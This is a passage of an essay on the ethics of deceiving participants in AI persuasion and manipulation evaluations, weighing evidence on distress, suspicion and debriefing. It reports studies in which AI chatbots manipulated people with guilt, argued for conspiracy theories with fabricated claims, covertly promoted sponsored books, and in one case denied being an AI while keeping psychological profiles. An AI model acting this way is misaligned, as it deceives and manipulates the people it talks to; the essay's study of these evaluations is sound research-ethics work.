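Some people would welcome the knowledge. Someone who discovers that she is easily flattered by a chatbot may be harder to defraud later. But that benefit doesn't settle who should decide whether to test her. Um describes a person who signs up for what she thinks is a test of cognitive ability, when the researchers are measuring her tendency to be dishonest. She might have refused that test even if the result would have helped her.

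The objection is only partly about deception, because a volunteer who joins an openly described test of persuasion can also learn that she is easily persuaded. But she accepted that risk, as people do when they take an IQ test. In a deceptive study, the researchers choose the trait and examine it without telling the volunteer.

Deception can also leave participants with a false belief about themselves. Clarke describes experiments by Bramel, who told men, untruthfully, that they had shown signs of sexual arousal at photographs of other men. Researchers can correct a falsehood they told outright, but the mistaken conclusions that participants draw for themselves are easier to overlook. A participant who gave money to an invented charity may conclude that the AI made a fool of her. But she also relied on the researchers' word that the charity was real, which was reasonable. In a considerate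 debriefing, researchers would tell her so, and add that if the AI changed her mind, it probably changed many other people's too, and that one shift on one topic reveals little about a person's character.

### Which lie is worse, a false partner or false stakes?

Milgram lied to his volunteers about both the fellow volunteer, who was an accomplice, and the shocks, which were fake. AI evaluators often use only one of these two kinds of lie. For example, researchers in one study might tell Priya that her chatbot partner is another participant. In a second study, they might tell her truthfully about the chatbot but invite her to give £1 of her bonus to a charity they made up.

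The false partner is more likely than the charity to have affected Priya's decision to join. Some people object to talking to an AI, and many more would object to discussing certain subjects with one. The charity probably made no difference to her decision, because she signed up for the fee and heard about the donation later.

Whether the deception changed what Priya did during the study depends on what she was deceived about. If the chatbot discussed whether colleges should pay student athletes, experiments with labels suggest that she would probably have responded in much the same way to an openly labelled AI. But false stakes, such as the fake charity, always undermine the choice that researchers use them to obtain. Nobody knowingly gives £1 to an organisation that doesn't exist, so everyone who donated did something they would not have done if they had known the truth.

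That makes deceiving participants about the stakes the worse wrong in a short, impersonal conversation. The wrong is small if the researchers return the £1, because Priya loses only the good deed she thought she had done. If they keep the money, the study is no longer harmless.

Passing an AI off as a fellow participant is worse when the conversation is personal. Suppose Priya tells her partner in the study that she is thinking of leaving her husband, or grows fond of this partner over a week. She has given her trust, and perhaps some affection, to someone who does not exist. She might have told an AI the same things, but that was her decision to make, and the researchers have no way to compensate her.

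### Does a manipulation test commit the wrong it measures?

Miller and colleagues see a conflict in all deceptive research, because scientists deceive people in order to find the truth. The conflict is sharper when the study tests manipulation. Google DeepMind's researchers include misrepresenting facts in their definition of manipulation, yet they misrepresented several facts to their own participants, some of whom gave up money as a result. A critic could say that the researchers manipulated participants more than the AI did.

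Resemblance alone doesn't prove this charge. A sparring partner hits a boxer as an opponent would, but this is training rather than assault because the boxer agreed to it. A participant can likewise agree to face the AI's tactics.

The charge is harder to answer for the researchers' own false statements, which that agreement does not cover. They can point out that they did not want the participant's money for themselves, limited what the AI could do to her, and told her the truth at the end. None of this is true of a scammer, so his conduct is far worse. These are reasons to excuse what the researchers did, but it is still manipulative.

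## Does deception harm participants or later research?

In the previous section's example, the volunteer was assumed to be unharmed. Deception could harm real participants in at least four ways.

A participant may feel distress, such as anger or humiliation, during the study or when she learns the truth. She may keep a false belief after the study ends, and repeat an invented accident figure to her neighbours months later. She may make a choice she would not have made if she had known the facts, such as giving £1 to a charity that doesn't exist. She may also lose trust in researchers or in people she meets online.

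These harms can occur separately. Someone who never learns that her partner was a chatbot feels no distress about it, but she still has the false belief. Someone else may not be upset by the debriefing even though an AI has just persuaded her to give up her bonus. Researchers have mostly studied distress and trust because they can ask about both on a questionnaire, whereas a participant can't identify a belief as false while she still holds it.

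### Comparing deceived and undeceived participants

*Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (Smith and Richardson, 1983) surveyed 464 undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments that term. Those who had been in deceptive experiments rated their experience more positively than those who had not. According to *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002), Christensen's 1988 review featured this survey prominently and concluded that participants "do not seem to mind being misled". Christensen also saw some evidence that people enjoyed deceptive experiments more than honest ones.

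Enjoyment is a poor test, though, because the students compared different experiments. They may have preferred the deceptive ones because these often have a story to follow, while an honest study may consist of an hour of word lists. In a conformity experiment that Ortmann and Hertwig describe, deceived participants were less bored than the others but more tense, and had a lower opinion of the research.

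A good average can also hide a bad experience for a minority. If 80 deceived students rate their experience at 6 out of 7 and 20 rate it at 3, the average is 5.4, still higher than for a group of undeceived students who all answer 5. In a criticism of the survey, Rubin pointed out that 20% of the students said they had been in an experiment that made them feel, for example, very nervous, humiliated, angry or wrongly deceived. These feelings were more common among students who had been deceived, though the correlation was imperfect.

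In their reply, *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception*, Smith and Richardson said they had studied students' overall impressions of taking part in research, rather than the effects of particular manipulations. This is a fair defence, but it means their survey cannot show which lies upset people.

Epley and Huff (1998) tested the effects of being deceived separately from the effects of learning about the deception. All participants took a reading test and received made-up feedback on it. In the debriefing, the researchers told only some of them about the deception. Bad feedback upset participants, but learning about the deception did little to upset them. Those who learned the truth expected to be more suspicious of future experiments, and this effect lasted for three months. They did not come to think of psychologists in general as less honest.

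*Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* (Boynton et al., 2013) tested false instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter. Neither the false instructions nor the false feedback harmed participants' mood or their trust in psychologists, but the unprofessional behaviour did. The two experiments had different results for false feedback, perhaps because the feedback was more unpleasant in one than in the other. In both, being misled about a task was not very upsetting in itself.

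Online workers seem to feel the same way. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, surveyed 1,209 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Respondents were least concerned about false study purposes and about researchers presenting two related studies as unrelated. They were most concerned about false feedback about themselves and about researchers measuring them without their knowledge, for example by filming them. Most (78%) thought researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose, but on average they guessed that only 54% of other workers would agree.

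These results suggest that a cover story about beta testing a finance platform causes little distress. They are less reassuring about an AI that uses guilt and fear on a participant, or about a partner she grows fond of, because those deceptions are personal.

### What the comparisons leave out

Most of the lies in this research were mild. In one experiment described by Ortmann and Hertwig, Aitkenhead and Dordoy misled people about why they were solving anagrams, in some cases while holding an ice cube. Participants were generally tolerant of the deception, more so than people who only imagined taking part, so imagined reactions may overstate the distress that a small deception causes. The experiment is not much of a guide to how someone will react to learning that a friend they have lost never existed.

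Many of the participants were also psychology students, who may expect some trickery and can ask the experimenter about it afterwards. Researchers who run persuasion evaluations on Prolific recruit adults of all ages and never see them. Some evaluators do screen their volunteers. For example, one recent study of friendship with an AI excluded people with mental health problems. This protects vulnerable people, but it means the results don't show how they would have reacted.

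Self-reports are also less reliable when the researchers asking the questions are the ones who deceived the participants. A participant may not want to seem gullible or ungrateful, and she may worry about her payment. This problem is common, and Milgram's questionnaire is an extreme case because it came with a letter defending the deception.

Finally, the participants who are most upset may leave before researchers ask how they feel. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants close the browser in anger, and that 1% of the remaining 950 report distress. The researchers would publish a rate of 1%, but the true rate, including the people who left, would be about 6%. Researchers who run evaluations online could reduce this problem by reporting how many people left at each screen, particularly the one that revealed the deception.

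### False stakes in a brain scanner

A recent experiment with false stakes shows how thin the evidence on distress can be. In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, Fede, Jefferson and Romines (2026) scanned the brains of 38 adults while they gambled with their own and other people's money. Each participant named the person they were closest to and an acquaintance, and the researchers added the name of a stranger. Everyone supposedly started with $5, and the researchers promised to pay each person their final total anonymously. In some rounds, the participant kept any winnings while somebody else bore any loss.

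The stranger did not exist, and the researchers did not pay the friend or the acquaintance. At the debriefing, the researchers gave the other people's money to the participant, who could pass it on or keep it. Participants therefore did not lose money because of the lie. Google DeepMind's published methods do not show whether the same was true of the donors and investors in its research.

When asked whether they had noticed the deception, 32 participants (84%) said they had suspected nothing. Five had been suspicious but unsure, and one had known something about it beforehand. Those who were unsure had often guessed that the stranger was invented, but not that the payments were. All six said they had still played as if the money would be paid as promised.

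Fede and colleagues write that, "anecdotally", no participants expressed distress, but they do not report measuring it. Participants had also just received extra money and were face to face with the people who had deceived them, so anyone who felt uneasy had reasons to keep quiet. Some may have left with an unwelcome insight about themselves, since people in the study were more willing to risk other people's money than their own.

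The sample is also too small to rule out a rate of distress that would matter in a larger study. If nobody in a group of 38 is distressed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 8%. Google DeepMind's study had 10,101 participants, so 8% of a study that size would be about 800 people. The experiment is better evidence that people believe false stakes than that they don't mind being deceived.

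### Learning that a trusted partner was an AI

Researchers have rarely measured how people react when they learn that a partner they trusted was an AI. The experiments that create such trust were mostly designed to measure the trust itself.

In the romance-scam study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, volunteers talked to their partners for a week and then read a message saying that one partner had been an AI, that the ethics board had approved the deception, and that the deception had been necessary. The researchers then asked whether they were surprised, whether knowing would have changed their responses, which partner they thought was the AI, and why. The question about changed responses is useful because it bears on whether people made choices they would not otherwise have made. But none of the four questions was about whether participants felt hurt, wished they had not taken part, or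 would now find it harder to trust someone online.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a procedure that psychologists developed to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people take turns answering questions, which can become increasingly personal. In this version, German students read answers that either an AI or real students had written in advance. In the first experiment, the researchers promised a human partner in the consent form, showed a fake waiting room that appeared to search for one, and added random delays to make the exchange seem live. Of the students whose data they analysed, 166 were reading answers from an AI playing an invented student.

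These 166 students came to feel about 1.2 points closer to their partner on a nine-step scale. When the questions were personal, they felt closer to the invented students than others did to the real ones (4.48 versus 3.85), and they revealed more about themselves.

The researchers emailed all participants the truth two weeks after they finished collecting data. Data collection ran from 3 March to 12 June 2024, so the earliest participants could have believed for nearly four months that they had confided in a fellow student. The timing also meant the study could not measure how participants reacted to learning the truth.

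Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers revealed its hidden incentive and asked them how strongly they agreed that the incentive was morally wrong. Their answers measure what they thought of the AI's goal, but not what they thought of the researchers for hiding it or how they felt about having followed the AI's advice.

An ethics committee should therefore treat the risk of distress from a false friendship as unknown. The absence of reported complaints is weak evidence of safety when nobody has asked participants, and experiments on milder lies are a poor substitute for asking. Evaluators could find out more with little extra work, because many already show participants a screen of questions after the study. They could add a few about distress, regret and trust, and repeat them a week later. They could also start with small groups and expand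 only if few people react badly. If 300 participants went through such a study and none had a serious reaction, the true rate of serious reactions would probably be below 1%.

### Why economists ban deception

Deception can also do harm that participants never notice, by changing how they behave in the next study. This is the main reason experimental economists don't allow it. Charness and colleagues note in *What is considered deception in experimental economics* that the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that use deception. Social psychologists have been far more permissive. According to Ortmann and Hertwig, the share of deceptive studies in a leading social psychology journal peaked at 69% in 1975 and was still between about 30% and 50% in the 1990s.

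Economists argue that deceived participants become suspicious and then behave differently. If participants stop believing that the money is real or that the other players exist, honest researchers can no longer rely on them to believe instructions. Participants' trust is therefore a shared resource, and a researcher who depletes it bears only part of the harm. Suppose that inventing a partner saves one laboratory £5,000 but makes 200 others each spend £50 on extra participants. Researchers as a whole then suffer a net loss of £5,000. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, a philosophical critique, calls this the argument from public bads.

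Deception can harm later research by making participants distrust researchers, even if the lie wronged no one. Ortmann and Hertwig suspect that researchers can also create this distrust by staying silent when they know that participants are assuming something false. For example, an evaluator who never mentions that the partner is an AI might avoid deception by the economists' definition and still leave participants wary of the next study.

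There is good evidence that being deceived in a study makes people expect more deception. Epley and Huff found this, as did Krupat and Garonzik (1994) in a survey of 255 psychology students. Being deceived once was enough to make students expect to be misled in other studies.

Suspicion changes behaviour in at least some experiments. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 studies of conformity that compared suspicious participants with the rest. In a typical conformity experiment, actors posing as participants give an obviously wrong answer to see whether the real participant goes along. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten of the studies, usually by a medium or large amount, and the other four showed no significant difference.

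Ortmann and Hertwig concede that they found no clear evidence that people become less cooperative merely from hearing about deception. But they suggest psychologists may have avoided this problem by recruiting students new to psychology. In a survey of 242 American psychology departments with participant pools, 93% recruited from introductory courses, whose students have had little time to learn about deceptive experiments.

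One anecdote suggests that suspicion of deception can harm participants as well as an experiment's results. MacCoun and Kerr (1987) reported that a participant in one of their studies had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five other participants said they had thought that he and the experimenter might be staging it. The most suspicious of them had studied psychology since high school, and another remembered reading about Milgram.

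### Do deceived people behave differently later?

In the experiment most relevant to AI evaluators, researchers led some participants to believe that a computer program was a human partner. For *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) recruited 261 people from a deception-free participant pool at the University of California, Berkeley, to play a game in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. Players had human partners in half the sessions. In the other half, 129 people unknowingly played with a program that imitated human play. The researchers told them the truth while they waited to be paid.

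Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study. The table shows how many came back.

| Group | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% | 51% |
| Women | 66% | 43% |
| Men | 48% | 65% |
| Paid according to the final round | 62% | 40% |
| Paid according to an earlier round | 57% | 56% |

The overall difference in return rates could have been due to chance, but deceived women were much less likely to return than other women, while deceived men were somewhat more likely to return than other men. As a result, men made up about 35% of the undeceived participants in the second study and 48% of the deceived ones. The deception would therefore have changed the mix of people recruited by a researcher who knew nothing about the first study.

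Deception also seemed to make people who had earned little less likely to return. The last round usually paid worst, and people whose payment depended on it may have wondered whether the researchers had rigged that too. However, Jamison and colleagues made many comparisons, and after they corrected for this, the only difference in return rates that remained significant was the one for women.

Every deceived participant had signed a form allowing the researchers to use their data, but many of the women did not return. A signature collected while someone is waiting for a cheque may therefore be weak evidence of whether she would take part again.

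Deceived players who returned did not share significantly less money with a stranger or betray their partner significantly more often than other players did. Jamison and colleagues had expected them to suspect another computer and cooperate less, because people tend to be less generous with machines. A more recent experiment reported in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) found the same tendency in five games when people knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions. Nine of the 65 deceived players did make contradictory choices in a series of gambles, compared with two of the 77 others. Jamison and colleagues suggest that the deceived players may have taken the research less seriously.

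Since only 55% of people returned, nobody can tell whether deception changed how individuals behaved or which individuals came back. Rahwan and colleagues describe a later replication that lost only 8% of its participants between the two stages and found no differences in behaviour. This is good evidence that being deceived once doesn't change how people play these games. The replication is less informative about who stays away, because the researchers designed it to minimise dropout.

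The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study, published online in 2019, in which Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch gave more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools honest tasks, such as dividing money with another person. They then asked about past deception and present suspicion. People who had been deceived before were no more suspicious than the rest, and the data favoured no effect of suspicion on behaviour by more than 30 to 1. In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) also found no significant effect on the validity of results in two experiments, one on being deceived and one on learning about deception indirectly.

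Krasnow and colleagues did not deceive anyone, so they had to rely on people's memories of past studies. Their results and the replication still count against the broad claim that deception ruins a participant pool. Jamison and colleagues raise a narrower concern for economists, that some people who have been deceived may not return for later studies.

The conformity studies suggest another exception. A participant who suspects that the other people in the room are actors has good reason to ignore their answers, whereas someone dividing $20 with a stranger she suspects of being a computer may have no obvious reason to change her mind about what is fair. Persuasion and reliance evaluations resemble the conformity studies, because a participant who suspects a trick can discount what the AI tells her. The reassuring results from economic games may therefore not extend to these evaluations.

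### Online panels

Many AI evaluators recruit from online panels, whose members may take part in several studies a day. Collins observes that economists and researchers who study human-AI interaction are "fishing in the same stream". He wonders how repeated debriefings affect panel members but doesn't claim to know.

Most Mechanical Turk workers have already been deceived in a study. Only 11% of those surveyed by Rahwan and colleagues reported no experience of deception, and the most common answer was that they had encountered four types. The most common types were false purposes and false roles, such as an invented partner. We would expect most workers to have been deceived even if few studies were deceptive. If one study in 20 misled its participants, someone who took part in 50 studies would have a 92% chance of being misled at least once.

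In such a pool, one more deceptive study probably adds little suspicion. That is a weak justification for running it, since every researcher can make the same argument. An experiment on the panel can also easily underestimate the total effect of deception, because nearly everyone in its undeceived group has been deceived by other researchers.

Unlike Krasnow and colleagues, Rahwan and colleagues found that workers who had been deceived in the past were more suspicious. But this did not affect how honestly they reported coin flips and die rolls when money was at stake. People were no less honest when the researchers tried to make them suspect a trick by telling them the study was about "Juggling Clowns". The workers' trust may be more fragile, since 31% of those who had never been deceived expected to lose trust in researchers if they were.

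Estimates of how many people suspect that their partner is an AI vary widely. When Ballot and colleagues told participants that a chatbot was human, they excluded nearly a third of them for doubting it was. Boissin and colleagues described their chatbot as an "expert", and 21% of participants suspected an AI. Kleinert and colleagues excluded only six of their first 359 recruits for doubting that the conversation was live. Their participants were students recruited mainly through German universities, and the conversations took place in early 2024, when fewer people may have expected a chatbot to write like a fellow student.

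Part of the variation in reported suspicion may come from how researchers ask about it. Ortmann and Hertwig cite a review of early deception experiments in which a median of 4% of participants were suspicious. Later studies that used different criteria typically found suspicion in between a third and two thirds of participants. Participants also hide what they know. In two experiments by Newberry (1973), an accomplice told participants about the study in advance, and between 30% and 80% later denied having heard anything. Barrett, who co-wrote a critique of questions about suspicion, told the Association for Psychological Science that psychologists assume, "without any evidence", that such questions work.

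A suspicious answer does not always mean that the deception failed. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* notes that suspicious participants in several studies behaved as if they had been deceived. Evaluators who automatically exclude suspicious participants may therefore be discarding good data, and they should report results with and without those participants.

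If suspicion does affect AI evaluations, it could make a manipulative model look safer than it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved opinions by 13.1 points when participants saw only an AI label, and by 6.3 when they had also read its secret instructions. Suppose that 30% of a panel had learned from past debriefings to assume that every chatbot in a study has a hidden goal, and that they resisted as much as people who had read the instructions. The measured effect would fall to about 11 points, although the model would be just as persuasive to unsuspecting members of the public. Reliance evaluations could have the same problem if panel members learn to look for planted errors.

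Suspicion would also weaken honest studies that use real human partners. If some participants doubt that their partner is human, any difference between how people respond to the human and AI labels would shrink. Researchers would have to recruit more people to detect it, or they might conclude that the label makes no difference.

The laboratory in Berkeley limits this damage by keeping two lists of volunteers, one of them for studies without deception. When researchers get permission to deceive volunteers on that list, the laboratory moves those volunteers to the other one. An online panel could do something similar by marking the accounts of people who have taken part in deceptive studies. But if other panels resemble Mechanical Turk, few of their experienced members would qualify for a deception-free list.

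## Does debriefing undo the deception?

Researchers who deceive participants usually plan to correct this in the debriefing. Review boards in the United States require debriefing statements, but according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, "evidence on their effectiveness is scant". *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) looked at 39 studies from 2021 that used the same upsetting procedure. Of these, 33 either did not mention a debriefing or gave no details of it, and none of the 39 reported whether the debriefing had worked.

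Researchers debrief participants to correct false beliefs, relieve distress, explain what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data now that they know what it is for. Debriefing cannot make a participant's earlier consent valid, but it may still help her. It can also achieve some of these purposes and not others. For example, a participant who reads that her partner was an AI now has an explanation of the study and no longer thinks she talked to a person, but she may still believe an accident figure the AI invented, and she may feel worse than she did before the debriefing.

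### Why a belief can outlive its source

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each student that they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. They then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance, and asked the students how well they thought they had really done. Students who had received high scores still rated themselves more highly than those who had received low ones.

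The likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student with a high score might remember that her friends always confide in her, and conclude that she is good at reading people. When the researchers withdraw the score, she still has the memory and the conclusion. In a second experiment, the researchers told some of the students that the scores were false and also explained this process to them. The added explanation generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves, while the ordinary debriefing left much of the effect in place.

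Miketta and Friese describe a simpler remedy by McFarland and colleagues, who told participants that both the test and the score were fake. This worked better than correcting the score alone. A participant who still thinks the test was real can go on wondering how she would have done on it.

In a persuasion evaluation, the AI supplies the reasons, so the participant doesn't have to think of them herself. If researchers tell her afterwards that the chatbot had instructions to persuade her, they discredit the chatbot, but she still remembers its arguments and may still find them good. A comprehension quiz like Google DeepMind's can show that she understood the disclosure, but not that she stopped believing what the AI told her. In a better debriefing, researchers would go through the false claims one by one and warn her that an argument can still feel convincing after she learns where it came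 from.

Detailed corrections seem to work on beliefs about facts. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led people to believe in, or even remember, an event that never happened, then debriefed them. The share who believed in the event fell from 52% before the debriefing to 6.8% immediately afterwards, and was 8% three days later among those who answered a follow-up survey. False memories faded more slowly, from 13.8% before the debriefing to 11% just after it and 6% at the follow-up.

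*Debriefing works* found similar results a week after a detailed debriefing about invented news stories. Most people who still remembered a story no longer believed it, and participants found the debunked stories less believable than invented ones they had never seen. A participant in a persuasion evaluation could likewise remember what the AI said about the bus lane and know that it was false. This is a reasonable standard for a successful debriefing, since researchers cannot make her forget the conversation.

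### Feelings are harder to correct

Miketta and Friese tested whether debriefing also repairs a bad mood. Across two experiments, 177 students played a four-minute computer game of catch with two other players, supposedly from other universities. The players and their universities were fictional, and a computer program controlled every throw. Some students received the ball a third of the time. The others received it twice at the start and never again, while the two fictional players kept throwing to each other.

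In the debriefing, the researchers disclosed all of this, including that chance alone had decided who would be left out. To continue, students had to confirm they fully understood that the other players were a computer program and that nobody had actually excluded them. Every student in the first experiment did so. Half the students rated their mood before the debriefing and half after it, so the researchers could see what difference the debriefing made.

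Reading the debriefing made little difference to how exclusion affected students' mood. Exclusion lowered positive mood by 0.65 standard deviations and raised negative mood by 0.77 among students who had not yet read the debriefing, compared with 0.65 and 0.67 among those who had. Excluded students who had read the debriefing felt about a quarter of a standard deviation better than excluded students who had not, but this difference could be due to chance.

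These experiments were too small to show that the debriefing was useless. Its benefit could plausibly range from slightly negative to nearly as large as the original harm. But excluded students clearly still felt worse than included ones after both groups learned the truth, so the debriefing did not remove all the distress. The distress was mild, though. In the second experiment, even excluded students averaged below 2 on a five-point scale of negative mood.

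Later the same day, the researchers also emailed a questionnaire to students in the second experiment. Those who had been left out reported thinking about the game more and feeling worse about it. The average reply came 42 hours after the session, but half arrived within about 11 hours, so the evidence is better for an effect lasting several hours than for one lasting days. Only 57% of students replied, and those who were still bothered may have been more likely to reply.

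An earlier experiment that Miketta and Friese cite may explain why telling participants the truth helped so little. People who knew before the game that they were playing with a computer still felt bad when it left them out. If the hurt never depended on believing the players were real, correcting that belief will not remove it.

The same distinction applies to AI evaluations. When an AI makes a participant feel guilty about her parents, the guilt doesn't depend on a false belief about the study, and she may already know that she is talking to a machine. Telling her that the researchers had instructed it to use guilt may help her dismiss the feeling, but she may also conclude that the AI made a valid point. If she has grown fond of an invented friend, the debriefing itself causes the distress, and making it clearer would not prevent that.

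Miketta and Friese suggest that researchers treat debriefing as a second experimental treatment that has to be at least as strong as the first. For example, participants who were made to feel excluded could write about times when other people liked and included them. This exercise relies on real experiences and involves no further deception, but Miketta and Friese did not test it.

### A second AI to correct the first

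The most ambitious debriefing of an AI evaluation so far was a conversation with an AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Their consent form, mentioned earlier, warned that information might be inaccurate. Each participant named a conspiracy theory she was unsure about and rated her belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to exchange up to ten messages with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory.

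Everyone who heard the case for a theory went through a two-stage debriefing. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably been exposed to false claims. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions, and was tasked with finding and rebutting each false claim. Afterward, participants rated their belief a third time.

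The table shows the average changes, in points, for people who heard the case for a theory. In Study 1, the AI was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and in Study 2 it was the standard version.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From then until after the debriefing | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

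The columns don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first row for participants' starting beliefs. One participant in Study 2, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and to 10 after the second. Most participants' ratings changed much less.

The correction also worked against stronger persuaders. In Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, and a conversation with the older GPT-4o reversed the effect. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, and people who talked to it believed them less afterward.

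These are good results, but they are averages. The average in Study 1 would be the same if a tenth of participants finished 20 points above their first rating and the rest finished about 9 points below it. Evaluators who want to know whether a debriefing left anyone misled should report how many participants finished well above their first rating.

The third rating also covered only the theory the participant had discussed. In Study 1, hearing the case for one conspiracy theory raised belief in others that the AI never mentioned, and increased trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A conversation that rebuts claims about aircraft trails may not remove a new suspicion about the moon landing.

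Another weakness is that the second AI was told to rebut false claims, but much of the first AI's case was true. Fact-checking software rated only 26.5% of the supporting claims in Study 1 as clearly false. In Study 3, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, and the share of false claims fell to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. An AI can mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. To correct this, researchers have to supply the missing context, which a list of errors would not include.

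### Is it repair or more persuasion?

After debriefing, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory believed it less than they had before the study. If debriefing is meant to restore participants' original beliefs, it went too far. The researchers changed participants' beliefs twice, first with the argument and then with the debriefing, and they were responsible for both changes.

In their favour, the second change was mostly towards the truth. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. It is also hard to rebut invented evidence for a theory without giving people reasons to doubt the theory. A teacher who corrects a pupil's mistake about the moon landing need not leave the pupil as uncertain as before. In Study 4, participants who had heard the case against a theory also received the correction, and their belief stayed down, so the debriefing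 did not simply push people away from whatever the first AI had told them.

But the participants had little way to tell the honest AI from the dishonest one. The standard GPT-4o had moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them, and they rated it as similarly unbiased in both roles. So a participant who agrees with the second conversation may have been persuaded again rather than understood what was wrong with the first. She may also have lowered her belief rating because the researchers had just told her she had been misled and she could see which answer they wanted.

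The design cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who had heard the case for a theory received both the written disclosure and the second conversation. A better test would give some participants only the written disclosure and others a list of corrections with links to the evidence. If the list worked nearly as well, it would be preferable, because participants could check the evidence themselves.

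Whether overshooting is a problem depends on the subject. It does little harm if a participant becomes surer that the moon landing happened. But if an AI persuades her to support police use of facial recognition, and the debriefing leaves her more opposed to it than when she arrived, the researchers have shifted her political opinion in a direction that no fact-check can justify. On contested questions, they should only correct the false claims and supply any context that the AI left out.

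Researchers cannot disclose the answers to some questions in a debriefing because the answers are not known. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them to the right or wrong answer. The researchers truthfully told them beforehand that the partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. Participants answered 55.1% of questions correctly when the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for wrong answers, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone.

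At the end, participants learned who their partner had been and what the correct answers were, except for questions about the near future, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. Those answers were not available for another two weeks. The researchers could have sent them later, or told participants immediately which of the partner's arguments were misleading. Debriefing also could not restore lost chances to win money. The most accurate participants received £10 bonuses, and participants who happened to receive more misleading arguments were less likely to get one.

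### Letting participants change their choice

Researchers can repair the effects of deception on a choice by letting participants choose again once they know the truth. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with 2,012 American readers of e-books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Each participant used either a search page or a chat with an AI to pick a book to receive after the study. The software had selected a fifth of the books at random as sponsored and promoted them without most participants knowing.

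Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking $1. Only about a third kept the book. After that, the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The second choice determined payment.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Picked a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing (percentage points) |
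|---|---|---|
| Search, listed first | 22.4% | −1.2 |
| Chat, listed first | 26.8% | −3.2 |
| Chat, AI persuades | 61.2% | about −5 |
| Chat, AI persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | −5.0 |
| Chat, AI persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | about −5 |

The change in the search group was not statistically significant, but the others were. A drop of 5 points from about 35% means roughly one in seven people who had kept their book gave it up when they learned the truth. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by the choices the AI led them to make.

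Another possible reading is that the AI had given people reasons to like a book, and those reasons still persuaded them after the disclosure, as happened with the students and the suicide notes. It is hard to tell which reading is right because participants could not pick a different book. If the AI had steered someone from a novel she would have loved to a sponsored thriller, she could only keep the thriller or take a dollar. Letting participants choose again from the catalogue would have been a fuller remedy.

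Participants who had seen "Sponsored" labels and a warning reacted as strongly as those who had not. Perhaps the debriefing made the manipulation clearer than the labels had. Participants may also have been annoyed with the researchers, or taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. All of them had told the recruitment site they were willing to join studies involving deception, so other people might react more strongly.

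After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid each person who had kept a book its retail price and encouraged them to buy it. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People who had given up a book because of the debriefing received $1, although keeping it would have brought them several times as much. The researchers had not deceived anyone about this, since they too had expected to send the books, but they could have offered everyone the choice again on the new terms.

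Letting participants choose again would also suit evaluations with false stakes. A participant who has given £1 to an invented charity could take it back or send it to a real charity with similar aims. The evaluator would also learn how many donors stand by their decision.

### Disclosure in stages

A one-screen debriefing may not be enough for a participant who has talked to an AI for weeks. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with an AI called Day over about a month. The consent form disclosed that Day was an AI that mimics human behaviour, but Day had instructions to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. The researchers also concealed that Day followed one of two strategies, exploring a subject in depth or changing subjects often, and that it kept a psychological profile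 of each person.

The researchers revealed this in an interview of at least 40 minutes. Participants first went through their own conversations and pointed out whatever struck them. They then read anonymous excerpts from other people's chats, and some began to notice patterns in Day's behaviour. Finally, the researchers showed each participant Day's profile of them, its stored memories, its tactics for talking to them and its goals for future conversations. Participants could ask questions, keep a copy of their data or withdraw it.

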